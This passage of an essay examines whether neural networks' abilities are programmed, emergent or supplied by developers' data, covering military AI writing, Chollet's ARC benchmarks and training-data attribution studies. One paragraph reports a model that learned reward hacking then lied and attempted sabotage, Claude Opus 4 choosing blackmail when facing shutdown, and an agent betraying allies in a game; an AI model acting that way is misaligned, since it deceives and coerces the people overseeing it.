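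They give the example of a Chinese commander whose outlook was partly shaped by the 1979 war with Vietnam and who may therefore be cautious in mountains. They argue that most automated models would miss this, but that a language model trained on Chinese military memoirs, doctrine and history could detect it. They also think a model trained on religious texts, manifestos and the testimonials of martyrs might help predict when a symbolic event will trigger a suicide bombing.

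A language model's training procedure, though, handles a memoir and a field manual alike, because both are text. The nurturing James and Brahimi propose is a choice of data, so their proposal is closer than its vocabulary suggests to the view that developers supply a network's abilities. It also doesn't require the model to have experiences, which many readers will take "consciousness" to mean. Their opening example, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, involves neither kind. They write that built-in sensors and "pre-programmed decision-making" took over when Russian jamming cut the drones' links.

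The article discloses that James has a financial interest in the subject as a founding partner of BOKA Capital, which has investments in military AI companies. The longer paper behind the article, *Conscious Advantage* (September 2025), has not been peer reviewed. James and Tennant call it a "conceptual preprint" that introduces a theoretical framework. It proposes a "Nurtured Kill Chain", which would add simulated human reasoning to each step of the kill chain, the military sequence from finding a target to attacking it.

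The central claim is still testable. James and Brahimi say that success would mean faster decisions and more accurate forecasts of escalation, checked against what adversaries did. Researchers could take two copies of a language model and train one further on the memoirs and doctrine, and the other on the same amount of unrelated text. They could then have both forecast decisions that commanders made after the training data ended, because a model trained on accounts of a battle can repeat what happened. If the first copy did better, the cultural material would have helped, although the result would not show that the model felt anything like fear or shame. James and Brahimi also write that everyday chatbots are "spontaneously" showing the beginnings of theory of mind, the ability to infer that others hold different beliefs. That claim needs to be checked separately.

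### "They emerged. They grew."

AND Magazine's *Do We Even Know What AI Is?*, an essay from May 2026, presents the popular form of these ideas. The magazine is a Substack newsletter, and the newsletter directory Reletter describes it in its *AND Magazine* entry as a collective of veteran US intelligence professionals. AND Magazine's *Our Team* page lists Sam Faddis, a retired CIA operations officer, as senior editor. According to Small Wars Journal's *Charles S. (Sam) Faddis*, he headed the agency's unit on terrorists and weapons of mass destruction in his last post before retiring in 2008. It is uncertain whether Faddis wrote this essay, so his career is background on the publication but not necessarily on the author.

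The essay opens with a quotation from Chris Olah of Anthropic, who spoke at the Vatican that month about finding "mysterious, even unsettling" things inside AI models. It then says that Anthropic has identified 171 concepts related to emotion in models like Claude, and that humans did not program them: "They emerged. They grew." This is right in the strict sense of "programmed", but the essay never mentions the text that the models learned from. Olah did, in *Address by Christopher Olah* (2026), where he said that models grow "on an enormous inheritance of human thought and speech" and are made "from our words". People write about fear and grief constantly, and a network would predict such writing better if it kept track of emotions. This makes it less strange that the models have internal states related to emotion, though it doesn't settle what those states are.

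Some of the essay's other statements go beyond its evidence. It concludes that models are self-aware from the finding that they have some capacity to report on their internal states. Olah spoke only of "evidence of introspection" and, after listing internal states that mirror emotions, said he didn't know what it meant. The essay also describes AI systems as "evolving and changing all the time". A company may release a new version every few months, but an ordinary chat doesn't change the model's weights.

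The alarming cases in the essay involve more human choices than it implies. A model that Anthropic trained on coding tasks learned to cheat to collect rewards, then lied and attempted sabotage. Nobody planned this behaviour, but people had set the tasks and the scoring that cheating could satisfy. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail 96 per cent of the time. The researchers had arranged for it to learn from emails that it would soon be shut down, and to find compromising information about the person responsible. These results are good reason for concern about what training can produce, but weaker evidence that the behaviour arose independently of anything people did.

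The essay also shifts its meaning of "programmed". It says that one AI agent betrayed its allies in a strategy game even though people had "programmed" it to be honest and cooperative. If training a system to be honest counts as programming it, then the fact that nobody wrote a rule for the other behaviours can't show that people had no part in them.

### Are networks confined to their training data?

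Vincent Carchidi, then at the Middle East Institute, took nearly the opposite position in *Should Strategists Worry About the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence?* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2023). He argued that defence planners assume without discussion that machines can reproduce biological intelligence. If machines can't, plans that count on steady improvement over ten or fifteen years may fail. He wrote that deep neural networks are "confined to the data on which they are trained".

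He gives three examples. CLIP, an OpenAI system that classifies images, identified an apple as an iPod because someone had stuck a label reading "iPod" on it. An amateur beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, by building a large loop of stones while playing decoy moves elsewhere on the board. Marines got past a DARPA system for detecting people by turning somersaults or hiding under cardboard boxes.

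Taken literally, "confined" is too strong. The modular addition network learned to get unseen sums right, and a pet classifier is useful only because it works on new photos. The examples better support the narrower claim that a network can fail badly when a situation differs from its training in a way that would hardly trouble a person. Allen's desert example supports this claim too. CLIP's mistake is slightly different, because the system applied a connection it had learned between printed words and objects to a new picture, where the connection led to the wrong answer. How far a network can go beyond its data depends on the network and the task, and a few failures can't establish a general limit.

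Carchidi's larger argument comes from the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop, who holds that computation alone can never produce understanding. Bishop relies partly on John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. The answers may be perfect, but the person understands none of the messages. Searle concludes that a computer following a program doesn't understand them either.

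Bishop infers from machines' lack of understanding that AI will always be prone to egregious mistakes and will never transfer knowledge smoothly from one field to another. But the Chinese Room's answers are supposed to be as good as a Chinese speaker's, so a lack of understanding doesn't by itself lead to mistakes. Bishop also has to show that a machine without understanding can't deal reliably with new situations, and the evidence for that has to come from how machines perform. Carchidi, writing in Military Strategy Magazine, calls the Chinese Room one of the most divisive problems in modern philosophy and says he is agnostic about Bishop's case.

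Carchidi's more lasting point may be that people misunderstand AI because they see it in human terms, an earlier argument he revisits in *The Evolution of How We Interpret (and Misinterpret) AI* (2025). He says humans' only example of fully autonomous behaviour is their own, and he wants people who work on autonomous military systems to study it, partly through cognitive science.

### What each claim would need

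Defence writers often make claims about training, deployment and understanding in the same paragraph, so it helps to consider separately what evidence each claim would need.

| Writers | Training | Deployment | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen; Johnson | Rules come from data that people provide. Testable: change the data. | Unfamiliar conditions reduce performance. Testable in trials. | No claim about inner understanding. |
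| Giordano | Abilities have a history and nobody typed them in. Testable from training records. | Future systems will keep changing with experience. Testable once they exist. | Systems will respond to meaning. Only the behaviour is testable. |
| James and Brahimi | Cultural texts improve simulations of an enemy. Testable with two copies of a model. | Commanders will decide faster and forecast better. Testable against events. | Models will have "nurtured consciousness". Not testable as stated. |
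| AND Magazine | Emotion concepts and deceit appeared unprogrammed. Testable by varying data and rewards. | Systems change all the time. Testable by comparing weights. | Systems are self-aware. Not testable as stated. |
| Carchidi, citing Bishop | Networks can't go beyond their data. Testable on new cases. | Gross mistakes will never end. Trials can measure the rate but can't prove "never". | Computation can't produce understanding. Behaviour alone can't settle it. |

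The deployment claims are often the easiest to check. An operator can record a fingerprint of the weights before a mission, a short code calculated from the whole file, and calculate it again afterwards. If the codes match, the network learned nothing lasting during the mission. The system may still behave differently if it has saved notes or received a new system prompt, so the operator has to record those as well. If the codes differ, the weights have changed, and the operator needs to repeat the earlier tests to find out whether the system has gained or lost any abilities.

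## The view that developers and their data supply the abilities

Some critics think it is obvious that people supply a neural network's abilities. A network can write software because the internet is full of software, and it does well on professional tasks because companies pay professionals to write such tasks down. Engineers also build assumptions into the network's architecture that make some things much easier for it to learn.

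### Knowledge sausage

Theodore Kim, a Yale computer scientist who simulates fluids for films, made this case bluntly in a 2023 Los Angeles Times opinion essay, *Can today's AI truly learn on its own?*. He objects to calling a network's abilities "emergent". In physics, he writes, the word describes complex behaviour that comes from simple laws. The Navier–Stokes equations are short, yet they describe both the steam over a coffee mug and weather systems hundreds of miles wide. Developers of language models, he argues, start with something more complex than what they end up with. They push vast amounts of text through a network repeatedly and get what he calls "knowledge sausage". He says a chatbot can write code because the internet contains a great deal of code.

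The file sizes given earlier support his view, since the K2 Team's training data take up far more space than its largest model's weights. Language models learn French grammar and Python entirely from text.

The sausage comparison fails because a sausage contains only what the butcher put in. A good way to compress a table of sums is to store a rule that generates them, and training gave the modular addition network one that appears nowhere in its data. So a network can be compressed data, as Theodore Kim says, and still contain a procedure that nobody wrote. His contrast with physics is also slightly too simple, because a fluid simulation needs a starting state and boundaries as well as equations, although these take up far less space than the text of the web. Kim says that a model's outputs arise "predictably" from its inputs, but he offers no way to predict from a body of text which abilities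 a network will gain.

Theodore Kim cites the linguist Emily Bender, whose argument is more about meaning than quantity. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words from its training data "without any reference to meaning". In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna call chatbots "synthetic text extruding machines". On this account, what looks like an ability comes partly from the people who wrote the training text and partly from readers, who tend to imagine a mind behind fluent sentences.

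This is a sensible warning about judging a system by its conversation, but it applies less to tasks with a checkable answer. If a program verifies a proof, or a system wins a game, the result doesn't depend on how generously someone reads it. The harder question about such tasks is how much of the answer the system already had.

### Buying skill

François Chollet, then at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a high score doesn't show whether a machine's skill comes from its own ability to learn or from its developers and their data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers can supply the skill by writing knowledge into it, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or by giving it more training data.

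Chollet's extreme case is a table that stores situations and good responses to them. Given a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored one and copies its response. With enough stored situations, such a table could play any video game, although it would barely generalise. He saw a similar weakness in OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after 45,000 years' worth of play. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions needed only days to find strategies that reliably beat it.

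Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. Leaving out some weighting, his formula is an average over many tasks:

intelligence = average of [skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

He measures the last three terms against the length of the shortest computer program that could do the task well enough.

- **Priors** are the share of that program that the system's starting state already provides. If the program is 1,000 bits long, and someone with access to the starting system would need only 200 more bits to write it, the priors are 0.8.
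- **Experience** is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, on the same scale. Repeating what the system has already absorbed adds nothing, but a slow learner that needs many repetitions has all of them counted.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is the share of the program still missing when someone has both the starting system and the simplest program that handles every training case perfectly. It is zero if that simplest program also does well enough on the test.

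Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.1 for both. The first had priors of 0.8 and needed experience of 0.1, so its ratio of generalisation difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11. The second had priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so its ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.33, and it gets three times the credit.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's definition, also expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficiency. This objection to the definition is fair, but the argument that developers and their data can supply skill doesn't depend on the definition.

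For a language model, the calculation also depends on which system is taken as the starting point. If it is a network with random weights, the pretraining text counts as experience. If it is the finished model when it is given a new puzzle, everything it learned in pretraining counts as priors. Either way, this information goes in the denominator of the formula.

Chollet's remedy was to test systems on tasks that neither the system nor its developers had seen, and he calls success on such tasks developer-aware generalisation. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, contains puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees about three examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge close to what he thinks people are born with, such as counting, simple geometry and the idea of an object.

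Developers found ways to prepare for this test too. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) describes several systems that researchers trained specifically on ARC puzzles. One of them, a network with only 7 million weights, reportedly scored 45 per cent. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which now runs the tests, says in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that it believes leading models have trained, by accident or design, on so many similar puzzles that little was left for them to work out. A developer can have a model invent and solve puzzles, check the answers with a program, train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeat this millions of times.

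The foundation's evidence includes a remark in the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received a puzzle as bare numbers but referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses this colour code, and the prompt didn't mention the code or name the test. The remark is good evidence that the model knew the format, but it can't show how much of the model's score came from practice.

### GPT-6 Astra and the games without instructions

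ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what counts as winning. To make practice less useful, the foundation made its secret games different from the 25 it published.

The score for each level is the human baseline number of actions divided by the system's number, squared. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. The best model at release scored 0.5 per cent overall.

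In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than with maximum effort on the Standard harness.

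OpenAI's engineers wrote the context management, so in one sense they supplied the extra points, but these features contain no knowledge of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. A person who forgot their plan after every move would also do badly. The adapter therefore seems to elicit an ability that the standard harness partly hides.

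OpenAI has an interest in conditions that suit its models, and ARC Prize still uses the standard harness to compare companies. TNW, which had itself compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, notes that this widely repeated comparison mixes results from the two harnesses.

A harness can also contain a strategy for particular games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from zero to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game but stayed at zero on another. In Chollet's terms, the researchers had added priors that suited some games and did not help with others.

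Astra's result is harder to explain this way. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. It kept notes in a compact shorthand of its own, recording where objects were, what the controls did and which moves to make next. Nobody could have written solutions into it for games that OpenAI had not seen. However, the foundation mentions a small risk of leaks, because testing a commercial model means sending the games to its provider.

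OpenAI could still have trained Astra extensively on similar games. The foundation had warned in April that a developer might train on large numbers of synthetic lookalikes, and a secret test can't rule this out because it hides the specific games but not their general type. Astra's skill is near the maximum and it needed little experience within each game, but its priors are unknown and may be enormous.

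Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that, before Astra, Chollet said a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize now calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but says it isn't claiming that Astra is AGI. In 2019 Chollet thought the deep networks of the day resembled his lookup table. That comparison no longer seems fair for a system that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people. His warning about scores still applies, because a score of 99.9 per cent doesn't show how much preparation went into it.

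### The market in tasks and expert answers

AI companies pay for reinforcement-learning environments in which their models practice, such as the K2 Team's sandbox with its verifier. Barber and Denain, writing in the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, say that these environments have become central to how the leading companies train their models. They cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The report doesn't establish how much Anthropic then spent.

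The large companies build environments themselves but also look for suppliers, according to an investor quoted by TechCrunch (via Shafaq News). Dataconomy reports that Mechanize, a start-up that reportedly works with Anthropic, was offering engineers up to $500,000 a year to build environments for tasks such as coding. Dataconomy also reports that Surge, a data-labelling company that reported annual revenue of $1.2 billion, had set up a unit for environments. Contrary Research reports that Surge also sells ready-made datasets that distil thousands of hours of expert reasoning. By 2026 suppliers were buying each other. Futurum Group's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training* covers Mercor's acquisition of Deeptune, a specialist in environments.

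These purchases are good evidence of what companies are aiming for. If a company pays for accounting tasks and its next model can do accounts, the ability was planned. But the products differ in how much of the ability they contain. An expert's worked answer shows the network a method. An environment sets a problem and checks the result, so the network has to produce the method itself. (Whether it learns that method from the rewards or already had it is a question for a later section.)

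*ARC-AGI-3* goes further and ties the whole pattern of AI's strengths to such investment. It says reasoning models can automate a field only if the base model already knows enough about it and there is an exact way to check answers. Both are expensive to provide, so companies start with the fields that promise a return. This fits the early success of coding tools, since programs are relatively easy to test. The explanation is harder to confirm for any single ability, because outsiders rarely know what a company bought or which model it used it to train.

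### What the wiring contributes

Developers also choose a network's design. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that design is important by pointing to animals, which he says owe most of their behaviour to their genes rather than learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another deer mouse species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

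The genome can't do this by listing every connection in the brain, at least in large animals. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Identifying the target of one connection takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits, so the full list would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters, at two bits each, so the list would be about 600,000 times too long. The genome must instead contain compact rules for wiring a brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and suggests that it helps animals because rules short enough to fit are also likely to work in many situations.

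This is good evidence that a learner's abilities can depend heavily on its design. It is weaker evidence about developers, because the animal's design came from natural selection over many generations. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" might be as good a name as "supervised learning" for the training of artificial networks, since that training has to accomplish what both evolution and individual learning do for animals. On that comparison, the training data supply part of what an animal inherits from its ancestors.

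Zador also expected that only a machine structured like the brain could match human abilities, and in 2019 he judged AI to be far behind a four-year-old in language and reasoning. Transformers, which share little of the brain's wiring, have since surpassed four-year-olds in much of both.

His best example from engineering is the convolutional network, which applies the same small group of weights to every part of an image, so whatever it learns about an edge in one corner also works in the others. The developer has built in an assumption about images without specifying any object that might appear in them.

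Dmitry Ulyanov, Andrea Vedaldi and Victor Lempitsky tested how much this kind of design contributes in *Deep Image Prior* (2018). They gave an untrained convolutional network with random weights fixed noise as input, then adjusted the weights until the output resembled a single damaged photograph. The network reproduced the photograph's natural structure much sooner than its speckle, so stopping early gave a cleaner image. To fill in missing patches, the researchers compared the output with the photograph only at the surviving pixels.

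On a standard set of noisy colour images, the network's best version scored 31.0 decibels, a measure of closeness to the original, compared with 31.4 for CBM3D, a well-known method designed by hand. The weights changed, but the network had no other picture to learn from, so its preference for natural-looking images came from the design. That preference covers features like edges and textures, but it doesn't enable the network to identify what the photograph shows.

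Jonathan Frankle, David Schwab and Ari Morcos came closer to recognition in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm* (2020). They froze a network's ordinary weights at their random starting values and trained only the normalisation parameters, two numbers per channel that rescale and shift its activity:

output = γ × (normalised activity) + β

A very deep network trained this way sorted small pictures into ten classes with 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, another network had the right answer among its top five guesses 32 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights elsewhere in the network worked far less well. Random wiring evidently contains many useful features, and training can select among them by strengthening some and switching off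 others. The selection still depended on labelled pictures, and fully trained networks do much better on both tests.

More data can make up for a less specialised design or, in Chollet's terms, experience can replace priors. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained transformers with few built-in assumptions about images. After training on about 1.3 million images, these did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks. When the researchers pretrained them on between 14 million and 300 million images, the transformers matched and then outperformed the convolutional networks.

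### Do different designs learn the same thing?

If data can make up for design, networks with different designs might come to represent the world in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that this is happening. They took about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar. They did the same for its caption with a language model, then counted how many pictures on the first list had their captions on the second.

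Better language models overlapped more with the vision models, reaching about 16 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. Huh and colleagues think this happens because pictures and text are records of the same world, which capable models learn to represent in similar ways. They left open whether 16 per cent means strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

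If they are right, a network's abilities depend more on its data and less on its architecture than it seems. But Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić have since narrowed the finding. They report in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that larger networks can get higher similarity scores simply because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

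*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), by Sophia Koepke and colleagues, casts doubt on the evidence from nearest neighbours too. The overlap between models' neighbours fell substantially when the researchers compared millions of items instead of about a thousand, and the remaining overlap reflected broad categories. In a small collection, the nearest match for a beagle may be whatever other dog is there, so two models can agree without sharing any finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend towards closer agreement doesn't appear to hold for newer language models.

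Even networks with the same output can differ inside. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues compared small networks that draw the same image. People had bred some of them over many generations by picking images they liked, and gradient descent had trained the others to copy the results. The bred networks often had a tidy internal structure, in which changing one weight altered one meaningful part of the image, while the trained copies were tangled. These networks are far smaller than a language model, but the result agrees with *The Clock and the Pizza*, where changes in design led networks to add numbers by different procedures. Data seem to strongly influence the broad categories a network learns, but the design and the training method also affect how it works inside.

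### Is chosen data a program?

If the critics are right about the data, the purchased skill and the design, then people supplied or selected nearly everything that shaped the weights, apart from the random starting values. That would not mean they programmed the network's abilities in the strict sense, which requires instructions for the behaviour. Chollet does write of systems "programmed through exposure to data", but he uses the phrase loosely and adds that such programming does not guarantee that a system will generalise.

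A more useful test is whether the people who chose the data could predict what the network would do and change its behaviour by editing the data. The person who wrote the truth table for OR could do both. An accountant who writes worked answers for a training set can expect the network to handle similar problems, though not always correctly. In cases like these, it is reasonable to call the dataset source code, as Karpathy does.

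Pretraining is different, because nobody can read all the data. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading without a break would need about 86,000 years to get through the K2 Team's 15.1 trillion tokens. Much of that text was synthetic, so it had no human author. The team chose sources, proportions and filters, but it couldn't have chosen each sentence with some behaviour in mind. Developers usually have to remove part of such a collection and train again to find out which abilities suffer without it.

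Astra's ability to play the secret games is even further from being programmed. OpenAI chose the training that made Astra good at exploring and planning, and that training may have included many similar games. But OpenAI didn't supply the rules of the secret games, so Astra had to work them out by playing.

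## Whether an ability was already in the training data

Nobody can read a whole pretraining corpus, so when a model does something unexpected, its developers may not know whether the training text contained examples of it. OpenAI's GPT-2 learned from documents in English, yet it could manage some basic French. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) mentions that some of those documents contained scraps of French, such as the phrase "Je ne suis pas un imbecile".

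Researchers have four ways to look for the source of an ability in the training data. The simplest is to search the data. They can also check whether a model does better on items that occur more often in the data, estimate which documents influenced a particular answer, or remove the suspect text and retrain the model. Retraining gives the best evidence, but it is expensive, so researchers mostly do it with small models.

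### Thirty million translations nobody planned

Google's PaLM, a 2022 language model with 540 billion weights, could translate, although its developers had not deliberately given it translations to learn from. Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) looked for translations in PaLM's 780 billion tokens of training data in *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*. One program labelled the language of every token and picked out passages that mixed English with another language. The researchers read 100 of the passages that mixed English and French and found that only about 20 contained translations. Others cited French titles or came from web pages where unrelated texts appeared together. A second program compared the sentences within each mixed passage and paired those that were close enough in meaning.

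The search found more than 30 million translation pairs between English and 44 other languages, though only 0.34 per cent of passages contained one. Bengali is among the 44, which matters for a well-known claim about a Google model that a later section examines. To check the quality of the pairs, the researchers trained an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of the French ones. It scored 37.3 on BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation collection scored 38.1.

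The search also showed a better way to prompt PaLM for translations. Researchers usually used English labels such as "French:", but many translations in PaLM's training data had labels in the other language, such as "Français:". Using these labels improved PaLM's translations from English by an average of 14 points on another 100-point scale, mostly because it wrote in the requested language more often. Earlier tests had therefore underestimated PaLM's ability to translate.

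The search of PaLM's training data left out translated phrases shorter than a sentence and translations that didn't involve English, so the data probably contained more translations than the researchers counted. Finding translations in the data also doesn't prove that PaLM's ability to translate came from them.

### Why 24 was easier than 23

If a model relies on particular items in its training data, it should do better on the ones that appear more often. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and a public training corpus. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, with two worked examples in each prompt. They also counted how often the first number in each problem occurred in the corpus.

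GPT-J got 36 per cent of the multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher when the first number was among the most common tenth in the training data than when it was among the rarest tenth, even though the rare numbers also occurred millions of times. It was more than 20 points more accurate when multiplying 24 than when multiplying 23. On addition problems, it got 88 per cent right, and the gap between common and rare numbers was only 17 points.

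A program that applied the school method of multiplication would do equally well with 23 and 24, so GPT-J had at best a patchy version of a general method. The correlation doesn't show what it did instead. It may have memorised products, or it may have represented familiar numbers more accurately and calculated better with them. Round numbers are both common in text and easy to multiply, which makes the effect of frequency harder to isolate. When converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, GPT-J was almost perfect after eight examples, and the gap nearly vanished.

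GPT-J came out in 2021, so its mistakes are little evidence of how well current models multiply. Repeating the test on a newer model requires its training corpus, which companies seldom release. The test could be repeated on at least one model from 2026, using the data the K2 Team published.

### Estimating which documents mattered

To find out exactly how much one document contributed to an answer, researchers would have to remove it, train the model again and compare the results. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents. Researchers can estimate the result with an influence function, which for a network with a single weight is

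influence = −(slope of the answer's log-probability) × (slope of the document's loss) ÷ (curvature of the total loss)

Suppose the slope of the document's loss is −4, meaning that raising the weight slightly would lower the loss at a rate of 4 per unit. The curvature, here 2, measures how sharply the loss on the rest of the data rises as the weight moves away from its trained value. If training gave the document a little more importance, the weight would rise at a rate of 4 ÷ 2 = 2 per unit of added importance. If the log-probability of the answer rises by 0.5 per unit of weight, the document's influence on the answer is 0.5 × 2 = 1. In a large model, the curvature is a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too big to compute, so researchers use approximations.

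In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) studied two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They estimated how much each of 5 million documents from the pretraining data influenced each model's answers to 80 questions. Half the questions asked for facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain. The rest involved simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line through two points.

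For the smaller model, the 500 most influential documents contained the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions, but for only 7 per cent of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30 per cent and zero. A lack of mathematical answers in the sample does not fully explain this gap, because the researchers found steps of the solution for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions in documents that had not ranked among the most influential.

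The documents that did rank highly often explained how to solve the problem. In a slope problem, for instance, the line through (2, 3) and (5, 9) has a slope of (9 − 3) ÷ (5 − 2), or 2. One highly influential document was JavaScript code that calculates the slope between any two points this way, and another was a multiple-choice exercise about the formula. The top 100 documents included an explanation of this kind for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence the answers to the others, even though the numbers were different. This was mostly not true of factual questions.

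These results suggest that the models had learned a method from many examples rather than looking up answers. The main weakness is that 5 million documents are a small sample of the pretraining data. The exact answers might be in rare documents outside the sample, although Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such elementary problems. The estimates also leave out fine-tuning and treat the attention part of the network as fixed. As a check, the researchers removed the highest-scoring documents from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random, so the scores identify documents that affect accuracy.

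In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), researchers added methods to the training data instead of looking for them there. They trained models on abstract procedural data before training them on ordinary language, code or mathematics, and the models learned better from the ordinary material as a result. The abstract data contained no facts about the world, so the benefit can't have come from stored answers.

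### Removing the text and training again

Briakou and colleagues could not retrain PaLM, so they trained smaller versions with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. About 0.5 per cent of the training examples contained translations. In some versions, the researchers replaced these examples with other bilingual text. They then asked the models to translate French, German, Spanish and Italian into English without any examples in the prompt.

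The smaller model's average score fell from 12.5 to 5.1 BLEU, a large drop for such a small part of the data. The larger model's score fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. Even when the researchers removed nearly all non-English text, the larger model scored 17.3. In that test, though, it could translate only languages in the Latin alphabet, which share many words with English, and some foreign text had probably slipped past the filters. Larger models seem better at learning to translate from such indirect evidence. PaLM had 67 times as many weights as the larger test model, so the experiment can't show how much PaLM needed its 30 million translations.

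Knowledge of specialised facts is harder to replace. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. To filter the data for some of the models, they listed 6,178 technical terms and flagged documents containing at least two. The strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, about 8 per cent of the pretraining set. A gentler one used a small classifier to choose some of them to keep.

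The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the filtered subjects. They first had to fix the test, because choosing the longest answer was right 46 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version that measured the probability the model assigned to each option without showing it the options together.

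| | No filter | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Filtered biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |

The filtered model did no better than chance on the version that is harder to guess. A low score doesn't prove that knowledge is absent, so the researchers also tried to elicit it. Developers often train a finished model to withhold dangerous knowledge, and a few hundred steps of further training can usually undo this. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the removed subjects, which is good evidence that they had never learned the material.

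The filtered models could still use the same information when it appeared in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. The filter had removed facts, but the models could still learn from many other kinds of text how to read a technical passage and draw an answer from it.

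Rathi and Radford removed material more precisely, one token at a time. They tried to remove medicine while preserving the rest of biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers replaced them with a placeholder that the models never had to predict. They trained models of several sizes this way. The largest, with 1.8 billion weights, scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

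To predict medical text as badly as the largest filtered model, an unfiltered model would need less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Much of what a model learns about medicine evidently comes from passages in documents that are mainly about something else, like the French in GPT-2's training data.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew, whereas removing translations mattered less in the larger of the two small PaLMs. The two studies measure different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable. But the difference may be partly because a model can work out a good deal about translation from text in each language, while it can't work out a drug's dose from text that never mentions it.

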